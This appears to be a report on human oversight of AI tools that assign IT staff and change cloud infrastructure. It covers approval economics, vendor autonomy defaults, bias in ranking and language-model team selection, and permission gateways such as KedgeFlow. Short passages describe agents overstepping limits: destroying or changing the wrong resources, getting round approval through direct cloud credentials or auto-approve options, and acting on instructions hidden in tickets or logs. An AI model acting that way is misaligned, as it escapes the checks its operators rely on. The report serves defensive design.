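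The firm should also write down what the tool has to provide at each degree of autonomy. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) does this for network and IT operations, listing the permitted tools, required evidence, checks, records and success criteria for each of four levels. An agent at the "analyst" level, for example, must cite the tool outputs behind its diagnosis and hand over to a person if it remains uncertain. Similarly, the invented firm could require every proposal to enlarge a database to include the database's recent growth, the extra cost and a way to reverse the change.

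### When approval pays for itself

For decisions that mainly involve money, the firm can check the table with a calculation. Let p be the chance that a proposal is harmful, L the loss if a harmful proposal goes ahead, and d the detection rate. Without approval, the average loss per proposal is

p × L

With approval, the reviewer stops a share d of the harmful proposals, but the firm pays for the review and for the delay. The average cost becomes

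p × (1 − d) × L + cost of review + cost of waiting

Approval is worthwhile if the second amount is smaller than the first, which happens when

p × d × L > cost of review + cost of waiting

Suppose an engineer costs $60 an hour, so a ten-minute review costs $10. With invented but plausible figures, two decisions from the table come out very differently:

| | Resizing a test server | Deleting live storage |
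|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm (p) | 2% | 0.2% |
| Detection rate (d) | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Loss if harmful (L) | $50 | $400,000 |
| Average loss that approval prevents | $0.70 | $560 |
| Cost of a ten-minute review | $10 | $10 |

The resize shouldn't need approval. Even a perfect reviewer would prevent only $1 of losses per proposal. If 900 of the firm's 1,000 monthly changes resembled this one, reviewing them all would take 150 hours, cost $9,000 and prevent $630 of losses. Approval would save money only if a bad resize cost more than about $714, which it easily could on a server that customers use.

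The deletion should need approval even though it is only a tenth as likely to be harmful. Keeping the storage for another day adds little to the bill, and a reviewer who caught only 2 per cent of harmful deletions would still prevent $16 of losses for $10 of work.

The firm can also lower L by keeping deleted storage recoverable for 30 days. A wrong deletion might then cost $500 instead of $400,000. Approval would prevent $0.70 of losses, the same as for the resize, and would no longer be worth its cost. This only works if somebody notices the mistake within the 30 days.

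People who design these systems disagree about whether AI agents should act without approval during an outage, when waiting matters most. *From Reactive to Autonomous* (2026), on cloud networks, favours agents that do not need approval for each action, with the aim of repairing faults within seconds or minutes. For safety, it relies on limited authority, limits on how far a mistake can spread, and automatic reversal. HashiCorp, which makes the infrastructure-as-code program Terraform, argues in *HCP Terraform is the control plane for AI-driven infrastructure* that an agent "can propose" but "should not decide."

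Whether to require approval depends on how quickly a person can respond. Suppose an outage costs $200 a minute and the agent proposes a repair with a 5 per cent chance of doing $20,000 of further damage. If the engineer reviewing it would catch 70 per cent of harmful repairs, requiring approval prevents an average loss of $700. If the engineer takes 15 minutes to respond and decide, waiting costs $3,000 and the agent should go ahead without approval. If an engineer already on duty can decide in two minutes, waiting costs $400 and approval is worthwhile.

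### What the calculation leaves out

The formula counts only the firm's losses, so it can miss unfairness to an employee. Suppose 5 per cent of the planning tool's small assignments are poor matches, each costing the firm $100, and the manager would catch 70 per cent of them. Approval prevents $3.50 of losses per assignment, while five minutes of the manager's time costs $5, so under the formula the tool would assign the work without approval. But if the tool keeps giving one developer the maintenance jobs, most of the harm falls on that developer. A manager who carefully checks each assignment can still miss the pattern, because each may look sensible on its own. The firm shouldn't use the formula to remove approval from any decision that scores above 0 for its effect on a person.

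Averages are also misleading for rare disasters. Suppose one deletion in 100,000 would destroy irreplaceable records and cost $5 million, enough to bankrupt the firm. With a detection rate of 0.7, the formula values approval at $35 per deletion, even though the firm could not spread the loss over many deletions. Approval also isn't enough, because the reviewer would still miss three in ten of the harmful deletions. It is safer to make such a deletion impossible for the agent, as *Containing the Autonomous Operator* does in production.

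Rare harm is hard to measure too. If the firm deletes live storage five times a month and 0.2 per cent of these deletions are harmful, it will see a harmful one about every eight years. Even after 100 deletions without a problem, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3 per cent. But the firm doesn't need a precise figure, because the decision to require approval would hold even if harm were 50 times rarer than assumed.

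The formula also treats proposals as independent. An agent that misreads one label may make the same $50 mistake on 200 servers within a minute, costing $10,000. A limit of 20 resizes an hour would cap the first hour's loss at $1,000.

Reviewers also reject some good proposals. If an engineer wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the good resizes, and each would have saved $20, the firm loses about $0.98 per proposal. That is more than the $0.70 in losses that approval prevents, so requiring approval for resizes would lose money even if the engineer worked for free. The detection rate may also fall as the number of approvals grows and reviewers pay less attention.

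### A two-by-two framework for planning tasks

Caraeni and colleagues, whose sprint-planning experiment favoured the hybrid team, propose a simpler way to divide planning work. They classify tasks by computational complexity (how much a task relies on large amounts of past data and numerical optimisation) and contextual ambiguity (how much it relies on unwritten knowledge, new dependencies or unstated preferences).

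| | Low contextual ambiguity | High contextual ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| High computational complexity | AI produces the result and a person confirms that it fits the situation: forecasting a team's pace, routine estimates | People explain the context and AI works out the numbers, in several rounds: the effects of a scope change |
| Low computational complexity | AI does the task alone: status reports, administrative documents | People lead and use AI's draft as a starting point: identifying risks, stating assumptions, contingency plans |

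Contextual ambiguity is close to the "missing knowledge" score above. Computational complexity indicates how useful a tool may be, but not how much damage it could do. Deleting an old storage volume takes little computation and may involve little ambiguity, so a manager who applied the framework to provisioning could fully automate the deletion. Caraeni and colleagues designed the framework for planning, where most mistakes start as words in a document, and it leaves out reversibility, blast radius and effects on staff.

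Their experiment provides some support for the bottom-right box, because the team that left risk identification to AI missed risks that the other teams found. It also provides some support for the top-left box, because the hybrid team, which reviewed the AI's forecast before using it, had a smaller forecast error than the other two teams. Support for the top-right box is weaker, because the people-only team recovered from the scope change almost as quickly as the hybrid team. The bottom-left box has no support, because the researchers reported no results on status reports or administrative documents.

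Caraeni and colleagues derived the framework from the same three teams, so the experiment can't also test it. They acknowledge that their findings may not apply to infrastructure projects or large organisations, and that the boundaries will move as models improve. Their rule that the team must write down risks the AI didn't identify takes little enough effort to adopt anyway.

### What developers want

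Choudhuri, Moussaoui and colleagues (2026), in *What Should I Do?*, asked developers themselves where AI belongs in their work. In 2025, they surveyed 860 developers at Microsoft and turned the answers into 35 guidelines. A year later, another 258 developers rated the guidelines. Of these, 217 worked at Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub and 41 at the drug company Pfizer. Three of the guidelines bear directly on assigning staff and changing infrastructure:

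| Guideline, shortened | Relevant to my work | Want to adopt it |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI to inform plans, schedules and resource assignments fairly, and demand that it disclose its assumptions | 78% | 79% |
| Prohibit AI from making consequential planning decisions, such as automatically assigning tasks | 92% | 84% |
| Prohibit AI from changing production systems, critical infrastructure, security settings or access rights on its own | 91% | 86% |

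Most developers, then, would accept a tool that suggests who should do a task but not one that assigns it automatically. The second guideline also covers architecture, business logic and unstated requirements, so its rating doesn't measure views on staffing alone. The researchers told participants to agree with a guideline only if they agreed with every part of it. Anyone who followed that instruction and wanted to adopt the guideline therefore opposed automatic assignment, but those who declined may have objected to another part of it.

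Senior developers were less likely than others to find the guideline on informing assignments relevant to their work (71 per cent against 85 per cent). Some participants wanted AI to do more. One thought that AI could make logistical decisions much better than people, and another wanted agents to have access to production as long as a human stayed in control.

These ratings show what developers want, but nobody measured whether projects that followed the guidelines went better. At most 84 people rated the guideline on production changes, so the true figure among similar developers could plausibly be anywhere from about 77 to 92 per cent. Only 8.3 per cent of the developers invited at Microsoft responded, and people with strong views about AI may have been more likely to respond. Choudhuri and colleagues surveyed developers, not the managers who assign them. Developers have good reason to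 prefer a person they can argue with, but they may not see how well their managers assign work.

Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, examined how much autonomy developers would accept from AI. Three AI models sorted 1,535 written responses from 448 Microsoft developers into five levels of autonomy, and two researchers who checked a sample largely agreed with the models. In 74 per cent of the responses, developers wanted AI to have no role, to give advice, or to produce work that takes effect only after they approve it. The typical limit was advice in design and planning, which includes project management, and action after approval in infrastructure and operations.

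This matches the scoring table fairly well, but it isn't independent confirmation of the guidelines. Both papers report inviting 8,000 Microsoft developers and receiving 1,193 responses, so they evidently draw on the same survey. Developers also accepted less autonomy for tasks they identified with and enjoyed, while the importance they gave a task made no clear difference. If a firm relied on a staff poll, the results would therefore partly reflect which tasks people like doing, which is useful to know but doesn't show where a mistake would do serious harm.

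### The settings that vendors offer

Many cloud agents already have settings that correspond to the degrees of autonomy, but the defaults vary widely:

| Tool | Default | Most autonomy available |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent | Asks before changing infrastructure, except in incident response plans and scheduled tasks, where it acts alone | Acts alone |
| Pulumi's Neo, when a user starts a task | Asks before previewing a change, applying it or opening a pull request | Never asks |
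| Pulumi's Neo, on a schedule | Never asks, but has read-only permission and submits changes as pull requests | Never asks, and has the user's own permissions |
| AWS Ops Agent | Reads data but can't change resources | Makes changes after approval |
| AWS FinOps Agent, for cloud costs (preview) | Reads data alone | Creates tickets, comments on them and posts messages |
| Google's Gemini Cloud Assist, in chat | Asks before any change | The same |

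Microsoft recommends requiring approval for incidents in production, but new incident response plans for its Azure agent let the agent act alone by default. Microsoft also suggests starting with approval for two to four weeks, then giving the agent autonomy in situations where people consistently approve its proposals. That is sensible for frequent, harmless changes such as resizing test servers. For rare deletions, a month is too short to reveal the risk, and people may be approving the proposals without reading them.

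AWS is more restrictive. According to AWS's *What's new*, the Ops Agent (formerly DevOps Agent) can't create or modify resources until a customer enables this. AWS also records who approved each action. In Classmethod's *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, an engineer who tested the feature reported that every change needs its own approval and that access is limited to the approved operation. AWS's *Document history* adds that users can run a repair plan one stage at a time, stop it and roll back its changes. The FinOps Agent is even more limited. AWS's *Agent guardrail controls* lists only three actions that affect anything outside the agent, all of them tickets or messages, so the agent can recommend a saving but can't resize a server to achieve it.

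Approval settings often cover fewer actions than their names suggest. On Azure, the approval buttons appear only for infrastructure operations, so the agent can send an email without approval. In chat, Gemini Cloud Assist uses the user's permissions and needs explicit consent to make changes, but Google Cloud runs the assistant's autonomous background tasks under a separate service account.

Pulumi's documentation is inconsistent about what "read-only" means for its AI agent, Neo. *Automations* says that a scheduled task with read-only permission can't write directly to a customer's infrastructure. But *Neo's permissions model* warns that the setting blocks changes only in Pulumi's own cloud service. Neo has instructions not to modify anything else, but the setting doesn't technically prevent it from reaching the customer's cloud accounts. A firm should plan for the weaker protection and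 give Neo cloud credentials that can only read.

A single setting can also remove the approval step. HashiCorp offers a connector that lets AI agents operate Terraform. According to HashiCorp's *Terraform MCP Server*, an agent can prepare a change, but a person has to approve it before it runs unless someone has turned on an "operations" option. That option enables tools that let the agent start changes that are approved automatically, including ones that destroy infrastructure.

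## Reviewing AI proposals about who works on what

The hypothetical firm's planning tool never assigns anyone without a manager's consent, so a manager sees all 100 of its monthly staffing proposals. Each proposal lists names with scores. A manager who doesn't know where the scores come from can only accept the top name or go by instinct.

### How a matching tool ranks people

Software like this is older than the current AI boom. IBM researchers described a program for matching the company's professionals to jobs in 2007, and HP's services business described its own planning optimiser in 2013. A simple matching tool works in five steps:

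- It turns the task into a list of required skills, hours and dates.
- It removes everyone who lacks an essential skill or has too few free hours.
- It puts each remaining person's skills, availability, cost and past ratings on a common scale, such as 0 to 100.
- It multiplies each figure by a weight and adds up the results.
- It sorts people by their totals.

Suppose the firm needs someone to move a customer's database to a new server, and three developers pass the second step. Higher scores are always better, so a high cost score means a low-cost developer. Cost counts for 10 per cent of the total score and past ratings for 30 per cent.

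| | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill match | 95 | 80 | 60 |
| Availability | 40 | 70 | 100 |
| Cost | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| Past ratings | 95 | 80 | 70 |
| Total if skill counts 40% and availability 20% | **77.5** | 76 | 74 |
| Total if skill counts 35% and availability 25% | 74.75 | 75.5 | **76** |

Moving five percentage points of weight from skill to availability reverses the ranking, even though the developers and the task are the same. Whoever set the weights at 40 and 20 probably couldn't explain why 35 and 25 would be wrong. The manager should therefore treat a three-point gap as a tie and choose among the three developers on other grounds.

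Some tools learn their weights from past records instead. At Meta, engineers who change code ask a colleague to review it, and a tool recommends reviewers. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) lists how much each kind of evidence contributed to the tool's predictions. The time a candidate had recently spent looking at the same engineer's changes contributed 34 per cent, and the number of reviews the candidate had been assigned contributed 31 per cent. Having worked on the files contributed only 5 per cent. The exact shares are uncertain because the measures overlap, but the model had mainly learned who usually reviews whose code, and the usual reviewer may not be the person who knows the code best.

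### Common faults in the ranking

Skill records go out of date. If Carla took a database course last month that should raise her skill match from 60 to 70, her total under the original weights should be 78, enough to rank first, but she stays last until someone updates her profile. Old records can also favour the wrong person. Meta's previous tool kept recommending engineers because they had once edited the files, even after they had moved to other projects.

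Ratings partly reflect opportunity, since developers can earn them only on work they were given. *Systemic Gender Inequities in Who Reviews Code* (Murphy-Hill, Dicker and colleagues, 2023) found unequal opportunity at Google, where the median male software engineer completed 215 code reviews in 2019 and the median female engineer 162, about 25 per cent fewer. Adjusting for team, role, seniority and similar factors reduced the gap to 16.8 per cent. Developers tended to pick men when they chose reviewers by hand, and Google's recommendation tool amplified this bias.

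It is less clear how much this harmed the women. When the researchers asked 178 Google engineers to sort 75 tasks, code review was the task most often described as time-consuming and of little help to performance ratings. But reviewing also spreads knowledge and lets engineers show their expertise. The same feedback would do more obvious harm with more desirable work, such as designing a new system.

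A tool that rewards similar past work, as ServiceNow's does, also tends to keep choosing the same experts. If Ana gets every database job, the firm comes to depend on her, and she may get tired of the work. The table doesn't show what Carla wants to learn, whether Ben gets on with the customer, or what would happen if Ana left.

People can also choose badly without a tool. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that code authors may keep choosing familiar colleagues as reviewers to avoid a rigorous inspection. It proposes a tool that weighs expertise and experience against workload and the benefit of spreading knowledge. That would help Carla, but someone would still have to decide how much her learning is worth compared with a faster job. A simple rule may be easier to defend, such as giving every fourth database job to someone who is learning, with an expert on call.

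### Automatic assignment at a Turkish bank

The fullest account of automatic assignment in daily IT work comes from IsBank, Turkey's largest private bank, and its software company Softtech. They receive about 350 reports of software problems a day, and each must go to the right team out of about 53 development teams. Help-desk clerks chose the team until January 2018, when a system called IssueTAG took over all these assignments. IssueTAG was trained on the previous 12 months of reports and predicts the team from a report's wording.

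Aktas and Yilmaz (2021), in *Automated Issue Assignment*, found that IssueTAG sent 83.1 per cent of reports to the right team, compared with 86.4 per cent for the clerks. At 350 reports a day, that means about 59 mistakes instead of 48. Yet the average time to close a report fell from 3.26 days to 2.61, and the clerks saved about five person-months of work a year.

The extra speed can't all be attributed to IssueTAG, because the bank changed its procedure at the same time. Previously, a team that received the wrong report usually sent it back to the help desk. Now the team passes it on directly, often to a related team whose work it knows. Aktas and Yilmaz also compared only the two months before the change with the two months after, without a comparison group. Still, the case suggests that making mistakes easy to correct can matter more than a few points of accuracy. This works because a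 misdirected report wastes only hours, far less time than is lost when a developer spends six months on the wrong project.

The clerks can't change IssueTAG's assignments. This leaves oversight to the people who receive the reports, who are better placed to spot a mistake because most clerks aren't technical. The firm in this report's example could do the same for small tasks by letting the team that gets a bug fix pass it on without asking the manager.

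Clerks and software both become less accurate when an organisation changes. After the bank moved part of its core system to new teams, the clerks' accuracy fell from 88.9 per cent to 81.9 and took two and a half months to recover. In tests, models trained on one month of reports were right 73 per cent of the time in the following month, but only 52 per cent a year later. According to *Using Screenshot Attachments in Issue Reports for Triaging* (2023), IssueTAG checks its own accuracy every day and retrains when it starts to fall. A staffing tool needs a similar check after every reorganisation, although nobody can tell the same day whether a staffing decision was right.

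Softtech deliberately limited its system to choosing a team. The system has no data on who is on leave, who is overloaded or who has just resigned, so people in the team decide who does the work. The more recent *Automated Bug Triaging using Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) goes further and trains a language model to assign bugs to developers. Softtech's objection still applies unless the model also has current data on leave and workload.

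Cloud providers use similar software for outages. *DeepTriage* (2020) describes a service in Microsoft's Azure cloud that recommends which team should handle an incident. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that 14.3 per cent of incidents detected by people had to change teams, compared with 9.3 per cent of those detected by monitoring software. One reason is that the monitoring software puts the name of the failing service in the ticket's title. A firm could try adding a field for the service's name to its own report form before it buys a prediction tool.

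### Taking workload into account

Tools for choosing code reviewers are closer to staffing tools because they recommend individuals. Rigby and colleagues tested three changes to Meta's tool in randomised experiments, so their evidence is unusually strong.

They first replaced the old tool with a faster one that used better data. One of the top three people it suggested took part in the review in 73 per cent of cases, up from 59 per cent with the old tool. This measure of accuracy treats whoever did the review as the right choice, which may not be true.

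They then tried to spread the work by dividing each person's score by a term that grows with workload:

adjusted score = score ÷ e^(0.1 × workload)

Here e is about 2.718. If workload means hours spent reviewing in the past week, someone with a score of 80 and six hours of reviewing drops to 44. A colleague with a score of 60 and two hours of reviewing drops to 49 and now ranks ahead.

Among 28,000 authors, the new ranking reduced the workload of the top-ranked reviewer by 18 per cent and accuracy by about 5 percentage points. Reviews took as long as before. A simulation on past data had predicted that workload would fall by 73 per cent and accuracy by 21 percentage points. The simulation overestimated both effects because authors didn't have to follow the ranking. When the top-ranked reviewer had free time but too little experience, authors chose someone further down the list. The share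 of changes for which they clicked the top name fell from 30 per cent to 20 per cent.

Letting authors choose protected the quality of the match, but it also left much of the work with busy experts. Meta considered the trade-off worthwhile and kept the new ranking. The gap between simulation and reality gives a firm buying a staffing tool good reason to distrust savings that a vendor has calculated from old records.

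Other companies had mixed results. Rigby and colleagues report that reviews at Microsoft became 14 to 21 per cent faster with a tool that considered workload, while Ericsson found no benefit from its own tool and dropped it. *Deep Learning-based Software Engineering* (2024) describes a company where a tool made relevant recommendations across more than 21,000 reviews, but there was no sign that it influenced people's choices. Accurate recommendations don't help if the tool only suggests people whom everyone had already thought of.

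In Meta's third experiment, authors had asked a whole team for a review, so each member could assume someone else would do it. The tool named one of the three best-ranked people, chosen at random, as the reviewer. Reviews took 11.6 per cent less time, and reviewers didn't seem to rush. Choosing at random from a short list of suitable people also breaks the habit of always asking the same expert. The manager could choose at random, or use a simple rota, when Ana, Ben and Carla are within three points of each other.

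### Bias when language models pick the team

A language model that reads staff profiles may be influenced by details irrelevant to the work. In *Nigerian Software Engineer or American Data Scientist?*, Nakano and Shimari (2024) used 3,657 GitHub profiles from four regions and asked ChatGPT to recruit six-person software teams. ChatGPT preferred some regions and tended to assign certain roles to people from certain countries. Swapping the locations in two profiles could change whom it picked, which is good evidence that location itself mattered.

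*Once Upon a Team* (Parziale, Voria and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test. The researchers sorted 1,000 GitHub profiles into groups of ten, with two people each from the United States, Britain, Brazil, India and Nigeria. Three inexpensive models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek Chat) chose six people from each group and gave each of them a task from a list of 56. Each model did this ten times per group, for 3,000 decisions in all. The researchers then adjusted for skills, experience and other details in the profiles.

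The clearest result was that people who listed their pronouns as "they/them" were less likely to be selected, with odds between 0.03 and 0.17 times those of people who listed "he/him". If a "he/him" candidate had a 60 per cent chance of selection, a similar "they/them" candidate would have a chance of between 4 and 20 per cent. Compared with "he/him" candidates, "she/her" candidates had slightly lower odds with GPT-4o-mini and about equal odds with the other two models.

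The paper's introduction doesn't match its tables on two points. The introduction says Nigerian candidates were less likely to be chosen, but in the tables their odds of being chosen were about 1.4 to 1.5 times those of Americans for all three models. It also says the models gave women supportive tasks and men technical ones. In the tables, all three models were more likely to give coding, rather than organisational or requirements work, to "she/her" candidates than to "he/him" candidates. The models treated groups differently, but not always in the way a manager looking for familiar stereotypes would expect.

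The statistical analysis also counts ten repeated decisions about one person as decisions about ten people, so the results look more certain than they are. All three models are old, and newer ones may behave differently. A firm can test its own tool with Nakano and Shimari's method by changing only the pronouns, name or country in a profile, running the ranking several times and seeing whether the person's rank changes. It can also withhold these details from the tool, and provide a time zone instead of a nationality if working hours matter.

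### Whether reviewers correct a biased tool

Much of the best evidence on this comes from hiring, which differs from task assignment. Recruiters judge strangers, usually once, while a project manager knows the staff, assigns them repeatedly and can often correct a mistake the following week. Knowing the staff helps, but it can also lead to favourites and grudges that a recruiter wouldn't have.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment that the European Commission's research centre ran with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The researchers first had 528 members of the public add up numbers and play a game about repaying a loan. The professionals then saw 12 pairs of these people and chose whom to hire or lend to. Their pay depended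 on how well one of the people they chose had done.

About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest had advice from a "generic" AI that used both, favouring men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

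The warning did not change how closely people followed the advice. Without AI, the professionals favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI. The fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality. Participants' own preferences affected their choices with or without AI.

People followed both tools only weakly, which Gaudeul and colleagues describe as algorithm aversion. Even when the AI clearly preferred one candidate, people chose that candidate only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI, but the researchers had built it from the same applicants' results, so it would probably do less well with new applicants. This weak influence was still enough to reverse the gender bias, so a manager who often disagrees with the planning tool can't assume that its biases have no effect.

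Wilson, Sim and colleagues at the University of Washington found much stronger influence in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025). They asked 528 people to screen job applicants with simulated AI recommendations. People with no AI, or with an unbiased one, chose applicants of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, they chose that group's applicants up to 90 per cent of the time. The two experiments differ in task, pay and kind of bias, among other things, so a project manager couldn't adopt a figure from either. In both, giving a person the final choice didn't reliably remove the bias.

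### Getting reviewers to look properly

Telling people to be careful may not be enough. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs with the help of an AI dashboard. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it didn't recognise an academic title. Participants could find these mistakes only by opening the applicants' detailed pages.

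Some participants were warned that the system might make mistakes. They opened about 15 of the most detailed pages on average for the first job, compared with 8 in the group without a warning. They also felt better about their decisions, but their decisions weren't significantly better (4.4 correct choices out of five, compared with 4.1). Telling other participants that they were legally responsible for the choice and would have to justify it had no clear effect on their checking or their choices.

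People who checked more chose better, with correlations of up to 0.49. But careful people may both check more and choose better, so this doesn't prove that forcing someone to open more pages would help. *The application of AI in digital HRM* (Malin, Fleiß and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern with the same kind of dashboard. Participants paid more attention to applicants near the top of the ranking, and those who searched more intensively, looking at all applicants about equally, chose better. Several researchers worked on both papers, so the two results support each other less than results from unrelated teams would.

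A manager is more likely to notice a good candidate whom the tool ranks eighth if it lists the suitable candidates alphabetically and shows the scores only after the manager has opened each profile. This is a guess based on the hiring results, but the change would take little effort to try.

### What workers think of algorithmic assignment

Workers don't always prefer to have a person assign their work. *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* (Bai, Dai and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment in a warehouse of the Chinese company Alibaba. Half the workers got their lists of goods to collect from a machine that they believed used an algorithm, and half got them from a person. The same rule determined the lists in both groups. Workers who got their lists from the machine considered the assignments fairer, by about one standard deviation,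 and collected goods about 16 to 18 per cent more efficiently. A second field experiment with other workers gave similar results.

Developers may react differently from warehouse workers, who mainly want to know that nobody is playing favourites, since one list of goods is much like another. Developers also care about what the work is and where it leads. The survey of Microsoft and Pfizer developers suggested that many are happy for AI to inform assignments but don't want it to make them.

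The bank's experience is closer to IT staffing, although IssueTAG assigns work to teams rather than individuals. Aktas and Yilmaz surveyed 14 of the 30 support staff who receive its assignments, and 11 agreed that it was useful. One who disagreed said that passing on a misdirected report takes time when nobody knows where it belongs or the right team refuses it. Soon after the launch, staff also began phoning to ask why they had received certain reports, especially misdirected ones. The developers hadn't expected this and added plain-language explanations.

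The warehouse workers judged an identical rule to be fairer when it came from a machine, so their trust was not evidence that the rule was fair. Developers who assume that a score is neutral may not complain about a biased one, so the firm can't treat their silence as approval.

### Reviewing a proposal step by step

For each proposal, the manager at the invented firm should be able to see

- when someone last updated each skill record, and how many jobs each rating is based on,
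- the weights and the scores of the next few people,
- whom the tool ruled out, and for which missing skill,
- booked hours and planned leave, and
- what kinds of work each candidate has had in the past six months.

If a decision will affect someone for months, the manager should form a view before seeing the tool's ranking. For a six-month placement, the manager would write down two names with reasons, then open the tool's list and explain any difference. Kupfer and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Langer and colleagues in which people who studied the applicants before seeing an automated ranking were more satisfied with their decision and more confident in their ability. This suggests that managers would accept the extra step, though it doesn't show that the participants chose better.

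A two-day bug fix doesn't justify the same effort. The manager can start from the ranking, look at three profiles, including one ranked lower, and decide. If five of the month's 100 proposals are long placements that take half an hour each to review, and the other 95 take five minutes each, the reviews take about ten and a half hours a month. Letting teams pass small tasks among themselves would further reduce the need for careful checking.

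The most useful person to ask is usually the one the tool proposed. That person knows about promises to other customers, half-finished work and skills that nobody has recorded. For longer placements, the manager should also ask the new project's technical lead and whoever would lose the person. The question should be open, such as "What would this get in the way of?", because "Is this all right?" invites a polite yes.

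Participants in the European Commission's follow-up interviews wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends such guidelines, along with regular monitoring of outcomes and feedback to decision-makers on their own possible biases. At the invented firm, a first version could fit on a card listing three reasons to choose someone else: the record is out of date, the person has a commitment that isn't in the tool's data, or the same person has had the last three jobs of this kind. It is harder to set rules for overruling a whole schedule.

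Someone should count each month how many assignments of each kind each person got. Suppose 20 of the month's assignments are maintenance jobs that any of ten developers could do, and one developer got eight of them. If the jobs were assigned at random, some developer would get eight or more in fewer than one month in 200. There may be a good reason, such as the developer having asked for them, but the manager should know what it is. The count should include the manager's own changes to the proposals, since these can introduce a bias that the tool didn't have.

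Staff need a way to object to their assignments, whatever rights to human review the law provides. They should see the main reasons for an assignment and be able to correct the facts behind it, such as an outdated skill record. If the manager who approved the assignment rejects the objection, a second manager should review the objection within a few days, before the work is too far along to hand over.

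Objecting must not count against the developer later. At Meta, engineers can resign from a review they don't feel qualified to do. The tool's model included the number of times each person had done so, but this had almost no influence on the ranking. A model trained on different records might learn to rank people lower for refusing, so the invented firm should keep refusals and objections out of its planning tool's training data.

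## Limiting what an AI tool can do to servers, storage and cloud accounts

Oversight of provisioning depends heavily on limits set in advance. Developers can object when they are assigned the wrong work, but if the provisioning agent changes the wrong server, the firm may first hear about it from a customer. Limits set in advance also apply no matter how busy the engineers are.

### From request to effect

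Suppose a customer asks the invented firm to encrypt the database that holds its orders. An engineer passes the request to the provisioning agent, and the change goes through six steps:

1. The agent finds the text file that describes the database and edits one line.
2. The infrastructure-as-code program compares the file with its record of what exists and lists the differences. This list is called the plan.
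3. Automatic rules check the plan, for example for machines above a certain price.
4. An engineer approves or rejects the plan, if the firm requires approval for this kind of change.
5. The program applies the plan by sending commands to the cloud provider.
6. The agent or an engineer checks that everything still works.

The edit in step 1 changes a single word, from "false" to "true". For a database on AWS, Terraform's plan would look roughly like this:

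```
  # aws_db_instance.orders must be replaced
-/+ resource "aws_db_instance" "orders" {
      ~ endpoint          = "orders.example.com" -> (known after apply)
      ~ storage_encrypted = false -> true  # forces replacement
    }

Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

The sign "-/+" means Terraform will destroy the database and then create a new one. AWS can encrypt this type of database only at creation, so the new database would be encrypted and empty. An engineer who wanted to keep the orders would make an encrypted copy from a backup and switch the application to that copy.

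Replacements like this are convenient when the old resource holds nothing of value. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, the agent that used Terraform did better than the others at switching a virtual machine to the cheaper "spot" type, because it only had to edit one value and Terraform did the rest. The other agents had to do each step themselves, and failed when they tried to save an image of the old machine. But anyone who reads only the edited line won't see that the old resource will be destroyed, so people and automatic rules should check the plan as well as the code.

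A useful rule for step 3 is that no plan may destroy a production database. Terraform's machine-readable plan records a replacement as two actions, "delete" and "create", so a rule that matches only resources whose sole action is "delete" would let the encryption change through.

The plan lists the resources that will change, but not which customers depend on them or how long the service will be down. It also covers only changes made through Terraform, so an agent that also has a password for the cloud account can skip all six steps. *KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026), a design for controlling agents in companies, warns that a firm has to find and restrict every such route, including remote sessions, administrators' programs and old access tokens.

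### Applying exactly what someone approved

An agent may apply a plan hours after an engineer approves it. In the meantime, the agent may have edited the file again, or a colleague may have moved live data onto a server that the plan will delete.

Terraform can save a plan and later apply only that plan. It won't apply the plan if its own record of the infrastructure has changed since the plan was made, and the agent then has to make a new plan and ask for approval again. But the record doesn't include changes someone just made directly on the provider's website, so Terraform may still apply an old plan to a server that is now in use.

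Agents that send commands without a saved plan can go wrong in more ways. He and Yu describe these:

- An agent has permission to take a test server out of service, but its request names a production database server.
- Two copies of an agent present the same permission at the same moment, and both pass the check.
- The provider's reply to a request gets lost, so the agent repeats the request. If it asked for ten new servers, the firm may now have twenty.

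An agent may do any of this by mistake, or because an attacker has hidden instructions in a support ticket or log that the agent reads.

KedgeFlow does not give the agent the credentials needed to make changes. A controller checks the agent's proposal and issues a signed permission for one action on one target with fixed details. The agent sends this permission to a gateway, a separate program that holds the cloud credentials. If any detail of the request differs from the permission, the gateway rejects it. Otherwise, the gateway marks the permission as used in a shared record before sending the command. If no reply comes back, the permission stays used, and someone has to find out what happened before the controller issues another. The agent's claim that a person has approved the change doesn't count as approval.

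He and Yu tested this with 82 permissions and 6,560 simultaneous attempts to use them. Each permission worked exactly once. They ran everything on one computer with a simulated target, so it is not yet known how well the design works with a real cloud provider. In another test, they deliberately made the policy too permissive, and the gateway carried out a harmful change as approved.

Exact permissions also don't prevent two sensible changes from clashing. In an example from He and Yu, a service runs on three servers and needs at least two. Two agents each get permission to take a different server offline. Either change would be safe alone, but together they leave only one server running. To prevent this, the target has to check how many servers would remain at the moment it makes each change.

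### The PocketOS deletion

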